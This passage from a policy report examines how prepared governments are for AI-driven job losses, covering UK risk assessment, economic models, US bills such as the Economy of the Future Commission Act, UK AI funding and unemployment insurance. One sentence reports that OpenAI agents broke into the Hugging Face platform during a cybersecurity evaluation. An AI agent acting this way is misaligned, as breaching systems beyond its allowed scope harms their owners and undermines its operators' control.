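A risk register works well for threats such as floods, which officials can rank by likelihood and potential damage. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment uses this method. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year.

For job displacement, the two-year horizon is a bigger obstacle than the likelihood rule. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance of mass displacement in the next ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 0.5% a year, roughly 500 times the minimum, so the likelihood rule would not exclude it. But if the displacement were due to start in 2029, it would not come within the two-year horizon until 2027. If a government began preparing then and needed five years, its response would not be working until 2032.

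The register also treats AI as a long-term influence on other risks rather than an emergency in itself. This is a sensible way to describe a slow fall in hiring, but it can leave no department in charge of planning for one.

The government partly compensates with a National Capabilities Assessment, which tests how well it could respond to emergencies in general. The 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, such as caring for large numbers of casualties. It was also the first to include a red team, a group whose job is to find faults in the plans.

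Any exercise reflects the choices of the people who design it. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, which once used 15 planning scenarios to list the capabilities the country needed. Twelve of the scenarios involved terrorism, so the list favoured responses to terrorism over responses to other disasters.

An exercise on AI and jobs would need an unusual design, because no single event, such as an explosion or an outbreak, would start it. Organisers could give officials invented hiring figures one month at a time, mixed with news about interest rates and announcements from AI companies, and ask them each month whether to act. If officials were still asking for more data after 18 months of figures, organisers would have found a tendency to delay that a scenario document could not reveal.

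### Estimates of job losses

Economic models can provide the numbers that scenarios lack. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, modelled four futures for British jobs. Vickers reports in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?* that in the future the institute considered most likely, nearly 1.5 million people lose their jobs over many years, and extra redundancies peak at almost 100,000 a year around 2040. In the most damaging future, which the institute thought unlikely, three million people lose their jobs and redundancies peak at 274,000 a year in the mid-2030s.

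The results depend heavily on how long the economy takes to create replacement jobs, which the institute put at five years in the likely case and ten in the worst. If F people lose their jobs every year and each takes T years to find another, the number out of work at any time settles at

F × T.

With 100,000 redundancies a year, unemployment reaches 500,000 if people take five years to find new work and a million if they take ten. Nobody has measured how long people made redundant by AI will take, so an economist could halve or double the unemployment estimate by choosing a different plausible value.

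Models also go out of date. In 2024 the Institute for Public Policy Research, another think tank, estimated that AI could already do 11% of the tasks in British jobs, rising to 59% in a second phase, when firms gave it more access to their systems. Carsten Jung, who works on AI there, told Vickers that the second phase might now come sooner than he had expected. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, were at an early stage when his team wrote the paper.

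British departments have published little modelling of their own. In July 2025, an MP asked the Treasury whether it had modelled AI's effects on the public finances. In its reply, *Economic Situation* (HM Treasury, 2025), the Treasury pointed to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that makes the government's official forecasts. When asked whether it had requested such work from the OBR, the Treasury said the OBR had discretion over what it published.

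Three months later another MP asked for an assessment of how AI-related job losses might affect unemployment benefit. The answer, in the Department for Work and Pensions' *Unemployment* (2025), began by stating that 1.69 million people were claiming such benefits, 73,000 fewer than a year earlier. These figures describe the present and do not help estimate how many people might claim in 2030. Vickers quotes another answer from the same department, also in late 2025, which said that no "current assessment has been made" of AI's potential impact on employment.

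In February 2026, Lord Pitkeathley told the House of Lords that the government did not appear to have tested a future in which AI displaces people faster than new jobs appear, according to the official record, Hansard's *AI* (2026). The minister, Lord Leong, had already said that the government was "planning for all possible outcomes". In March an MP asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology what assessment it had made of AI's effect on employment over the next five years. Its reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentions "a range of possible futures", the department's January assessment, its training programme and the planned AIEI, but gives no estimate. In June the government published a scenario like the one Lord Pitkeathley had described, but without the numbers needed to plan for it.

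Departments may know more than they publish, so the government may be better prepared than its answers suggest. A Whitehall source told Vickers that the government had commissioned several pieces of research on AI and jobs, "none of it for external consumption", and Vickers suspects that ministers did not want to alarm voters. The Government Office for Science also reports that the government's AI and Future of Work Unit and the AIEI are working on more detailed analysis. Outside economists cannot check the assumptions in unpublished research, and local councils and colleges cannot use it to plan.

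The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) looks much further ahead in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), which presents scenarios for the next 50 years and discusses how AI might affect workers' share of national income, and therefore tax receipts. Its baseline assumes that productivity will grow by an average of 1.4% a year and so double by the mid-2070s. At three times that rate, productivity would grow almost eightfold. The OBR stresses that such projections are very uncertain. Even an accurate 50-year average could hide a severe shock. For example, a million people could lose their jobs in the 2030s and find others in the 2040s with little effect on the total by 2075.

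Australia has chosen to monitor AI's effects before trying to forecast them. *The AI and employment in Australia report* (2026), from the country's employment department (DEWR), sets out a way to use survey data and online vacancies to detect whether AI is already affecting jobs. The department states that it did not design the framework to forecast outcomes. This avoids false precision, but planners still have to decide what they would do if the indicators began to change.

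### Europe's preparedness for AGI

Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, reviewed about 300 sources and concluded that Europe is not adequately prepared for AGI, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. They think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. RAND Europe, a research organisation, published the study in December 2025, and its authors released it again in May 2026.

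They assess whether European governments understand what is happening in AI, how strong Europe's position in the industry is, and whether its policies are robust. They find gaps in all of these:

- Governments have limited knowledge of progress at the leading AI companies.
- European companies' models are 6–12 months behind the best.
- Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.
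- European start-ups attract a small share of AI funding, few of the top researchers work in Europe, and electricity costs far more than in the United States.
- Strategies are fragmented between the EU and its member states and do not match the scale of the possible disruption.

Most of these gaps concern Europe's ability to build AI and to bargain with the countries that do. That ability affects who receives the profits and could determine whether European firms have access to the best models. But a country could host many data centres and still be slow to help people who lose their jobs. The first finding matters most for employment, because governments that learn late what AI can do will also be late to ask how it will affect workers such as clerks and programmers.

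Negele and colleagues recommend that the President of the European Commission order a report on AGI preparedness, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. It would cover how to benefit economically while remaining independent, how to prepare institutions and societies for rapid change, and how to keep the world stable. Such a report could bring scattered work together and attract political attention, but the Commission and the 27 member governments would still have to carry out its recommendations.

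The European Commission's experience shows why long plans need regular revision. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its 2021–2027 budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. She now expected this to happen in 2026, more than two decades earlier and before the budget period ended.

### Expertise inside government

This kind of analysis needs people who understand both AI and public policy. Ministries that cannot match AI companies' pay can still get some of this expertise from outside advisers. Sixteen outside specialists advised on or reviewed *AI Scenarios 2030*, including the economists Diane Coyle and Anton Korinek and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. But such specialists return to their own jobs, and each department must then work out what the scenarios mean for schools or benefits.

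Rules on staff numbers can be as much of an obstacle as pay. Emran Mian, the top official in the UK's science department, wrote to a parliamentary committee in May 2026 about replacing temporary contractors with permanent technical staff. He argues that this will need help from the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, such as exempting programmes for new recruits from headcount limits (Mian, 2026, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*). Such limits can make a contractor easier to hire than a permanent employee, even if the contractor costs more and takes the knowledge away when the contract ends.

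Officials could also get more done by using AI themselves. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 government capabilities they had identified, because they ran out of working hours. They also tried having language models produce ratings, as a step towards collecting judgements from many more experts. A ministry could similarly use language models to draft hundreds of variations on a scenario, or to check how a proposed benefit rule would treat thousands of invented claimants. If companies adopt such tools much faster than ministries do, officials will be trying to analyse rapid change with slower methods than the firms causing it use.

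Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (2026) told parliament that its staff may use AI tools in their daily work, but that officials remain responsible for developing policy and legislation. Keeping officials responsible is a reasonable safeguard, especially if several departments use the same model, because it could make the same mistake in all of them. Access to the tools does not show that officials use them for difficult analysis.

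Departments' staffing plans also contain forecasts about AI. In January 2026, the head of the UK tax authority told MPs that he expected it to be "broadly the same size in 2030", with AI assisting staff and some retraining (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC perm sec says AI adoption won't reduce staff numbers*). That fits the Slow Burn or Augmented Growth scenarios. In Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote office worker does by 2029, so keeping the tax authority the same size would mean choosing to keep staff whom AI could replace.

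### What readiness rankings measure

International rankings summarise a country's preparedness for AI in a single score. The best known for the economy as a whole is the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which covers four areas. A country could score highly in any of them and still have important questions to answer in the hypothetical case of the missing junior jobs.

| Area | What a high score suggests | What it leaves open |
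|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Firms and households can easily use AI | Whether firms will use it to replace beginners |
| Human capital and labour market policies | Workers have useful skills and some support | How soon help would reach someone who has never worked |
| Innovation and economic integration | Companies can develop new technology and trade | Who would receive the gains |
| Regulation and ethics | Laws can adapt to digital business | Whether ministers would act in time |

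Good infrastructure could bring disruption sooner, because firms adopt AI more easily where connections are fast and computing is cheap. The Government Office for Science considers high adoption necessary for significant job displacement. A poorly connected country would score lower but might have several more years before AI affected its office workers.

Oxford Insights' expanded ranking comes closer to answering this question, but rankings only show how countries compare with one another. If every government needed five years to respond to a shock that unfolded over two, even the top-ranked one would respond too late.

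### Two alternatives to a ranking

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how well a society could withstand particular harms from AI. It sorts indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely or more severe, such as poverty or heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what a country can use right after harm occurs, such as emergency services. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce the danger over the long term, such as training more cybersecurity specialists.

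They tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. The test revealed practical weaknesses, including in stockpiles for health emergencies. But they often struggled to find recent data, and they had no standard for how much resilience is enough. Many of their sources were rankings, so the results still depended partly on how other countries performed.

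The framework does not yet cover jobs, but its three groups would suit them. Vulnerability could be measured by the share of workers in clerical jobs that AI can do, coping capacity by the number of days between a new benefit claim and the first payment, and adaptive capacity by the number of people that colleges could retrain in a year. A minister could use each of these measures to decide what to improve, but could not do so from an overall score such as 0.7.

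Mengesha and colleagues use capability-based planning, which starts from what a government must be able to do. Planners choose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm, and write eight scenarios for each type of threat, one for every combination of answers. They then rate each government capability against every scenario on whether it applies, whether the government could use it in time, whether anything else could replace it, how effective it would be, and how much harm it might do to others.

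A government can rank capabilities by applying different rules to the same ratings. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is at least moderately effective without serious side effects. A stricter rule counts only those in which it would be decisive on its own. In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Under the stricter rule, however, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI system already in use. Mengesha and colleagues treat these figures as illustrative because at most two people rated each capability.

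Their scenarios concern security emergencies, but a labour ministry could apply the method to the five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030*. Being able to pay benefits to people with no work history would be useful in all five, because some people lose jobs or fail to find a first one even in the mildest. Being able to train people to oversee AI would lead to new work mainly in Augmented Growth, the only scenario with many such jobs. The ministry could rank these two abilities without agreeing on which future was most likely.

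Mengesha and colleagues also find this missing from *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes possible worlds without setting out what the government would need to be able to do in them. Of the two alternatives, the framework from Gandhi and colleagues suits a finance ministry or an international lender that wants to know where a country is weak, while capability-based planning suits the department that has to decide what to build next. Neither would show that a capability works in practice, so officials still need exercises to test it.

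### Poorer countries

Poorer countries would find all of this harder. Gandhi and colleagues suggest measuring a country's general vulnerability with indicators such as national income per person, the share of people living on less than $2.15 a day, and tax revenue as a share of the economy. These indicate how much money a government could raise in a crisis and how many people have no savings to fall back on. If recent data were hard to find for Australia, they would be even harder to find for a country whose statistical office can afford a labour survey only every few years.

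In many low-income countries, most people also work informally, without an employer who reports their pay. Officials therefore have no payroll records that would show a fall in hiring. Unemployment insurance, where it exists, covers few of the people who might need it.

A poorer country could also lose jobs because of decisions made elsewhere. If a British insurer replaces an overseas call centre with AI, the job losses do not appear in British statistics, and the workers' own government may not know about the insurer's plans. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, wealthier and faster-adopting countries pull further ahead in both scenarios where AI progress continues at its current pace. In the Open Frontier scenario, cheap models spread economic opportunity widely, but most countries outside the United States and Europe come to depend on Chinese suppliers.

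These governments can build on existing work. The Government Office for Science hopes that other countries will use its scenarios, and a small planning ministry could adapt them without assembling 70 experts. It would have to replace the British details with details from its own country, such as how many people work in call centres for foreign firms and how much money workers abroad send home. Five researchers built the first version of the capability ratings, so a ministry with a similar team could at least begin with the capabilities it expected to need most.

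## How much policy has followed the warnings, and what explains the gap?

Warnings about AI and jobs have led to many proposals but little policy. Members of the US Congress introduced six bills in one year, and the best-known ones were still in committee in mid-2026. The UK government has gone further by founding the AIEI, though it spends many times more on AI security. Weak evidence of harm explains why governments have not paid for large programmes, but it is a poor explanation for the slow progress of cheap, bipartisan US bills to collect better data.

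### Mentions, surveys, hearings and bills

The simplest measure of policy attention is how often legislators mention AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 1,889 mentions in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, 21% more than in 2023 and over nine times as many as in 2016. But a mention can be a single remark, and the total covers deepfakes and chip exports as well as jobs.

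Surveys can reveal concerns that officials have not acted on. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI*. A majority supported government oversight of AI, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. However, these officials do not write national benefit law, and supporting a policy in a survey does not commit them to acting on it.

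Hearings take more effort, but counting them reveals little about their content. A Senate subcommittee on employment held one on July 29, 2026, 16 days after the release of "We Must Act Now". According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), its Republican chair and its senior Democrat both urged support for the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, the main data bill. The witnesses also wanted better data but largely played down mass unemployment. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce organisation in Indianapolis, was more worried that young people would lose the jobs in which they gain experience. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work warned that a company that automates the demanding parts of its jobs may stop producing its own future managers. A count of hearings would include this one as attention to AI and jobs, but it gave senators more reason to collect data than to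 spend money on support.

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills between March 15, 2025 and March 15, 2026 that explicitly aimed to assess or address AI's effects on work. They mostly concerned data and training, and all six were still proposals at the time of GovAI's review. Later bills were bolder. One would tax AI tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and use the money to create jobs in construction and care if AI caused mass unemployment (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Another, according to Senator Mark Kelly's office, would create a federal trust fund for workers and make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into it (Office of Senator Mark Kelly 2026, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*).

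The number of bills can make interest look broader than it is. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, helped introduce two of the six bills GovAI counted and later sponsored the Workforce Transparency Act, which would let AI companies report how people use their products.

The number of laws passed can understate Congress's interest. Only about 2% of bills in recent Congresses have become law. If each of the six bills had an independent 2% chance, there would be an 89% chance that none passed (0.98⁶). Congress also enacts many proposals by adding them to larger bills. The lack of a law is therefore weak evidence that Congress is neglecting this subject more than others.

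Spending is a clearer sign of priorities. The PREPARE Act would authorise $53.5 million over five years, including $24 million for better forecasts, but Congress would still have to provide the money later (American Action Forum, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*). Federal agencies have already committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research (Tech Policy Press 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Equal budgets would not mean equal attention, however, because laboratories need expensive equipment, while economists mainly need salaries and access to data.

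### The Economy of the Future Commission Act

The most ambitious attempt to make Congress plan for AI's economic effects is a pending bill, the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*. Warner and the Republican senator Mike Rounds introduced it on March 11, 2026. It would create a temporary commission, with a budget of $5.25 million, to recommend laws on AI education, retraining, unemployment insurance and tax.

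The commission would have ten voting members, four of them members of Congress and six outside experts. In each chamber, the majority party's leader would choose three members and the minority leader two. Deputy secretaries from the departments of education, labor, commerce and the Treasury would attend without a vote. The bill calls for "consensus" recommendations and requires one co-chair from each party, but decisions need only a simple majority. If one party controlled both chambers and everyone voted along party lines, its six appointees could outvote the other four.

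| Time after the bill becomes law | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 45 days | Congressional leaders appoint the members |
| 60 days | The commission holds its first meeting |
| 7 months | It publishes an interim report with estimates of job changes and tax revenue |
| 13 months | It sends Congress a final report with proposed laws |
| About 15 months | Four departments each submit an assessment of the report |
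| About 17 months | The commission closes |

The interim report would be the hardest part. The commission would have about five months after its first meeting to estimate how AI will change employment five and ten years ahead in each of about 1,000 industries. It would also have to state how confident it was, which is sensible because nobody knows how to make these roughly 2,000 forecasts well. The bill asks for figures by industry but not by occupation, so a college that read that insurers will employ 5% fewer people would still not know whether to stop training bookkeepers.

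The commission's federal revenue estimates could be more useful. It would have to publish them for five and ten years ahead and discuss whether AI is likely to raise or lower them.

The commission could also require companies to hand over documents, which the Labor Department's planned AI Workforce Research Hub cannot do under its voluntary agreements. This would help if an AI developer or a large employer refused to share its data. But the commission's records would be exempt from freedom of information law, so outside economists might be unable to check its work. The bill also adds ten other subjects, including energy for data centres, self-driving vehicles and robots in government, so the commission's staff would have to divide their time.

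Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced a House version in April. Jacobs says in *Rep. Obernolte, Rep. Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) that young people constantly tell her they are terrified AI will take their jobs. The House bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026). The Senate bill was in the Commerce Committee with no vote scheduled, according to Modern Action's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so unless both chambers pass this one before January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

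If the bill had become law the day it was introduced, the interim report would have been due in October 2026. If the next Congress enacts the same text in March 2027, the final report will be due in April 2028. If it then took two years to legislate and two more to build a benefit system, as in the earlier illustration, help would reach people in 2032.

Private groups are doing some of this work in the meantime. Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a former Speaker of the House, lead the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, which plans to spend a year writing policies for several possible futures. In December 2026 a task force organised by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, published 19 recommendations that it wants designed or implemented, ideally within 12 to 24 months, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.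 AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026). Such groups need not wait for Congress, but they cannot compel companies to hand over records or government departments to respond.

### Security and social effects in the United States

The US government has moved much faster on AI security. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review. That month the administration also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use, and asked OpenAI to limit a model's release. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) calls this an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight of the most advanced AI.

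The administration returned to voluntary agreements on September 29, when Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House 2026, *Fact Sheet*).

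Deadlines for the accord soon followed. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Voluntary deadlines may slip, but journalists and legislators can check whether they are met. By contrast, the AI Workforce Research Hub had not opened 13 months after the AI Action Plan called for it.

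Part of the difference is that governments have a small number of obvious people to contact about security. The president can gather the heads of six companies and ask each to hire an auditor. Employment depends on millions of employers making separate decisions, such as whether to hire a junior bookkeeper, and none of them is responsible for the total number of jobs.

### The UK package of October 2026

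The UK government announced its largest recent package on AI risks on October 24, 2026, four days before the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises to protect the country from AI-enabled threats, support British firms and avoid leaving workers behind. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds up the individual sums:

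| Programme | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | Security | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | Security | £120 million |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | Security | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield | Security | £60 million |
| Sovereign AI Fund | British AI companies | £60 million |
| Research and procurement | Domestic technology | £60 million |
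| Local partnerships | Regional economies | £30 million |
| AI Economics Institute, over three years | Research on economic effects | £23 million |
| Chip-design academy | Skills | £18 million |
| AI challenge prize | Innovation | £15 million |

Security receives £415 million (67%) of the £621 million, and the AIEI receives 4%. A single £25 million challenge fund for cyber security firms is larger than the institute's three-year budget.

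The ratio of security spending to research on jobs is uncertain. HM Treasury also announced £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs and industry, and EconoTimes lists this separately without establishing whether it overlaps with the institute's budget. If the £10 million a year is new money, the research total over three years is £53 million, and security receives about eight times as much. If it includes the institute's budget, the research total is £30 million and the ratio is about 14 to one. The security sums may also cover different periods. Reports also differ on the size of the package. Reuters and Sky News put it at about £600 million, while *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) gives more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms in the Budget itself.

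There are good reasons to spend more on security, since an engineered disease could kill many people before a government had time to respond, whereas a government can at least partly compensate people for lost income. The AIEI may also not need hundreds of millions. Its £23 million comes to £7.7 million a year, which would pay for about 77 people if each costs £100,000 in pay and overheads. A group that size could do substantial research, provided it can get the data.

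The government is spending even more on building and using AI. In June 2026 it announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £200 million package to encourage adoption (Stan 2026, *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform*). An earlier package for AI and quantum technologies was worth £2.5 billion (Public Sector Executive, *Chancellor unveils record investment to secure UK’s position as AI world leader*). The previous Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, aimed for the fastest AI adoption in the G7 (UK government, *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*). If this succeeds, Britain may become more productive, but its ministries will have less time to prepare for any displacement that follows.

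### Three theories of political attention

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon tries to explain why governments act on some problems and leave others alone for years. He describes three "streams" that mostly run separately. Problems attract notice when an indicator changes or a disaster happens. Specialists develop policies, often long before anyone wants them. Politics changes with elections, public opinion and new ministers. Kingdon argues that a major decision becomes likely when the three meet. He calls this a policy window, and it may soon close.

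This fits the American record well. Many policy options are available. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts those for helping workers into four groups: brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. But no event or indicator has made job loss look urgent, since overall unemployment is still low.

AI security has had such events. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was seeking to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act, a major AI bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes a "familiar pattern" in which a laboratory releases an alarmingly powerful model and officials scramble to respond. A gradual fall in junior hiring does not give officials a single event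 of this kind to respond to.

Kingdon's theory is hard to prove wrong, because an observer can explain any failure to act by saying that the streams had not met. It also does not specify the level of unemployment at which a window would open. Its advice to have a bill drafted before the window opens is still useful, because officials will not have time to write a good one once it does.

The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic. In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), he argued that public attention to many problems passes through five stages. Experts know about a problem before the public does. An event then causes alarm and enthusiasm for solving it. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, interest declines, and the problem then receives only occasional attention. Downs expected this when most people do not suffer from the problem, when its causes also benefit a majority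 or a powerful minority, and when it is no longer exciting.

AI's effects on jobs meet at least the first two of Downs's conditions. Most workers still have jobs, and employers and customers gain from cheaper services. But attention has not yet followed the whole cycle. Members of Congress have kept introducing new bills, although the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers, complained that the Senate had not considered comprehensive legislation nearly two years after a bipartisan group published a plan for AI policy. If displacement spread, the first condition would no longer hold, and interest might not fade.

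Downs noted that institutions founded during the period of enthusiasm often outlast it, which is a reason to give the AIEI secure funding while ministers are interested. If its three years of funding begin in April 2027, they will end in March 2030. In the two most disruptive of the UK government's official scenarios, sudden changes to the workforce begin in 2029, so ministers could be deciding whether to renew the institute's budget when they most need its work.

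In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that policy usually changes little for long periods and then changes suddenly. Politicians can attend to only a few subjects at once, so they leave most of them to specialised committees and agencies that share a settled view of the problem. Change comes when opponents persuade people to see the problem differently or take it to a more sympathetic institution, and the attention they gain then attracts more.

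The burst of security measures in June 2026 looks like one of these sudden changes, although the voluntary accord in September suggests that the administration had not abandoned its earlier approach. Policy on AI and jobs is still in the slow period. Two or three years is too short to test the theory properly, because the evidence for it comes from decades of laws and budgets.

Supporters of the commission are already trying to recast the issue as one of national security. In *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), Rounds calls American dominance in AI a matter of economic and national security, and the head of the Special Competitive Studies Project describes a prepared workforce as a national security priority. This framing could win votes from legislators who care more about China than about unemployment insurance. It could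 also shift the commission's work towards training people for the AI industry and away from supporting people who lose their jobs.

### Other explanations

The Trump administration expects AI to help workers more than it replaces them. Its AI Action Plan states that AI will complement Americans' work, though it also directs the Labor Department to use available money to retrain workers displaced by AI. Officials who believe this have little reason to build a larger benefit system, but they have a reason to collect data, which could show that they are right.

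Disagreement among experts has a similar effect. Economists are divided on whether AI will reduce the number of jobs, so ministers can find a respected economist to support almost any decision. This helps explain why Congress has not passed a token tax, but not why data bills have progressed slowly. Banks and Hickenlooper want better figures, and so did the witnesses who doubted that mass unemployment was coming.

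Elections also favour delay. If a response takes five years to prepare, members of the House of Representatives who fund it now will face voters in 2028 and 2030, before anyone has used it. Elections can draw attention to an issue too. The Raimondo–Ryan commission sees the coming year as a "rare window" to influence candidates for president before they settle their programmes. But politicians can show concern by introducing a bill, which is much easier than passing one.

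Lobbying is harder to assess because US lobbyists must report their total spending and the subjects they discussed, but not how much they spent on each subject or which side they took. Large technology companies have publicly supported modest measures. Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft endorsed Warner's commission. Google has also endorsed several bipartisan bills on AI and work, and in June 2026 it added eight more proposals on training, worker support and technology that helps people. It would therefore be wrong to blame these companies for blocking all action on jobs. But they may still prefer commissions and training courses to a new tax on their products, and their endorsements do not show how hard they would fight one.

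Divided responsibility is a stronger explanation. According to the official record of the U.S. Congress, the House sent the commission bill to five committees: education and workforce, oversight, energy and commerce, transportation, and science. It did not send the bill to Ways and Means, which handles taxes and unemployment insurance, two of the commission's main subjects. The final report would go to 12 committees and four departments. If each can reasonably expect another to take the lead, none may take responsibility for the report. British MPs have met the same problem when asking departments about job losses. The Treasury issued its October announcement with the ministers for AI and security, and no employment minister is listed.

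Even a widely supported bill has to compete for time in Congress, so combining several measures in one larger bill could help. In June 2026, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with provisions on layoffs, on workers who raise concerns about AI, and on federal monitoring of the labour market. But *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, notes that much of the debate has been about whether the act should override state AI laws. Including the data provisions in the larger bill gives them a faster route to a vote, but also means they could fail because of an unrelated dispute.

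### When limited action is reasonable

Some of this inaction may be good judgement. GovAI warns against both overreacting to fears of job loss and preparing too little. Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center who testified at the July hearing, said the early evidence did not show broad job losses from AI. Josh New of SeedAI, a non-profit group that supports the commission, says there are still "far more questions than answers" and wants analysis instead of alarm.

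By this standard, the British government's approach is easier to defend than the American one, because Britain has funded a research institute without committing to a large benefit programme. The same reasoning supports the PREPARE Act and the commission, which would improve the evidence before Congress had to choose a response. People who think the evidence is too weak for action have especially good reason to support both.

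The commission would also be cheap enough to justify even if a shock were unlikely. Suppose there is a 5% chance of severe displacement, and the commission's advice would then save each worker it helped $10,000. The commission would be worth its $5.25 million cost if it helped 10,500 workers when displacement happened (0.05 × 10,500 × $10,000). This calculation leaves out the possibility that the advice is bad or that Congress ignores it. Legislators could also use the commission as an excuse to postpone simpler measures, such as adding questions to surveys, until it reports 13 months later.

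## Could existing tax, benefit and retraining systems absorb a large shock?

A rich country could afford to support 5% of its workforce through a year without work, mostly by borrowing. Getting the money to the right people would be harder, and existing retraining schemes are far too small to prepare that many people for new jobs. If the job losses lasted, governments that rely on taxing wages would probably have to change what they tax.

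### Unemployment insurance

American unemployment insurance is a joint federal and state programme that replaces part of the wages of people who lose a job through no fault of their own. States pay for it mainly with payroll taxes on employers. Workers generally qualify if they earned enough over about 12 months and are looking for a new job. Those rules exclude most freelancers and gig workers, many part-time staff and people seeking a first job, as Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out.

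In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that almost 75% of people who might qualify for unemployment benefits never apply. Some do not understand the rules, and others give up on a complicated application. Equitable Growth also cites an analysis showing that claims in 2026 did not rise in line with unemployment.

Most US states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12. A federal-state programme called Extended Benefits can add 13 to 20 weeks when a state's unemployment is high. It has worked so poorly that Congress has passed temporary expansions nine times.

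States also cap the weekly payment, which matters for AI because many of the most exposed jobs are well paid. The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a bill introduced in October 2026 by U.S. Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats, would raise these limits. It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and to replace 75% of a worker's wages, based on the best recent quarter, up to a cap of at least two-thirds of the state's average wage. In a state where the average wage is $1,200 a week, the cap could be as low as $800. With that cap, someone who had earned $800 a week would get $600, or 75%, while a programmer who had earned $2,400 would get $800, or 33%.

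Opponents of higher benefits argue that they discourage people from looking for work. A study of California records from 2000 to 2020 found little sign of this, and Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites similar findings for the extra weeks of benefits that Congress added during the Great Recession and the pandemic. When North Carolina cut its benefits in 2013, unemployed people ended up in worse-matched and lower-paid jobs. But these studies mostly cover benefits well below 75% of wages, and recessions after which employers started hiring again, so they are weaker evidence about a generous benefit in an occupation that never recovers.

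### What happened in 2020

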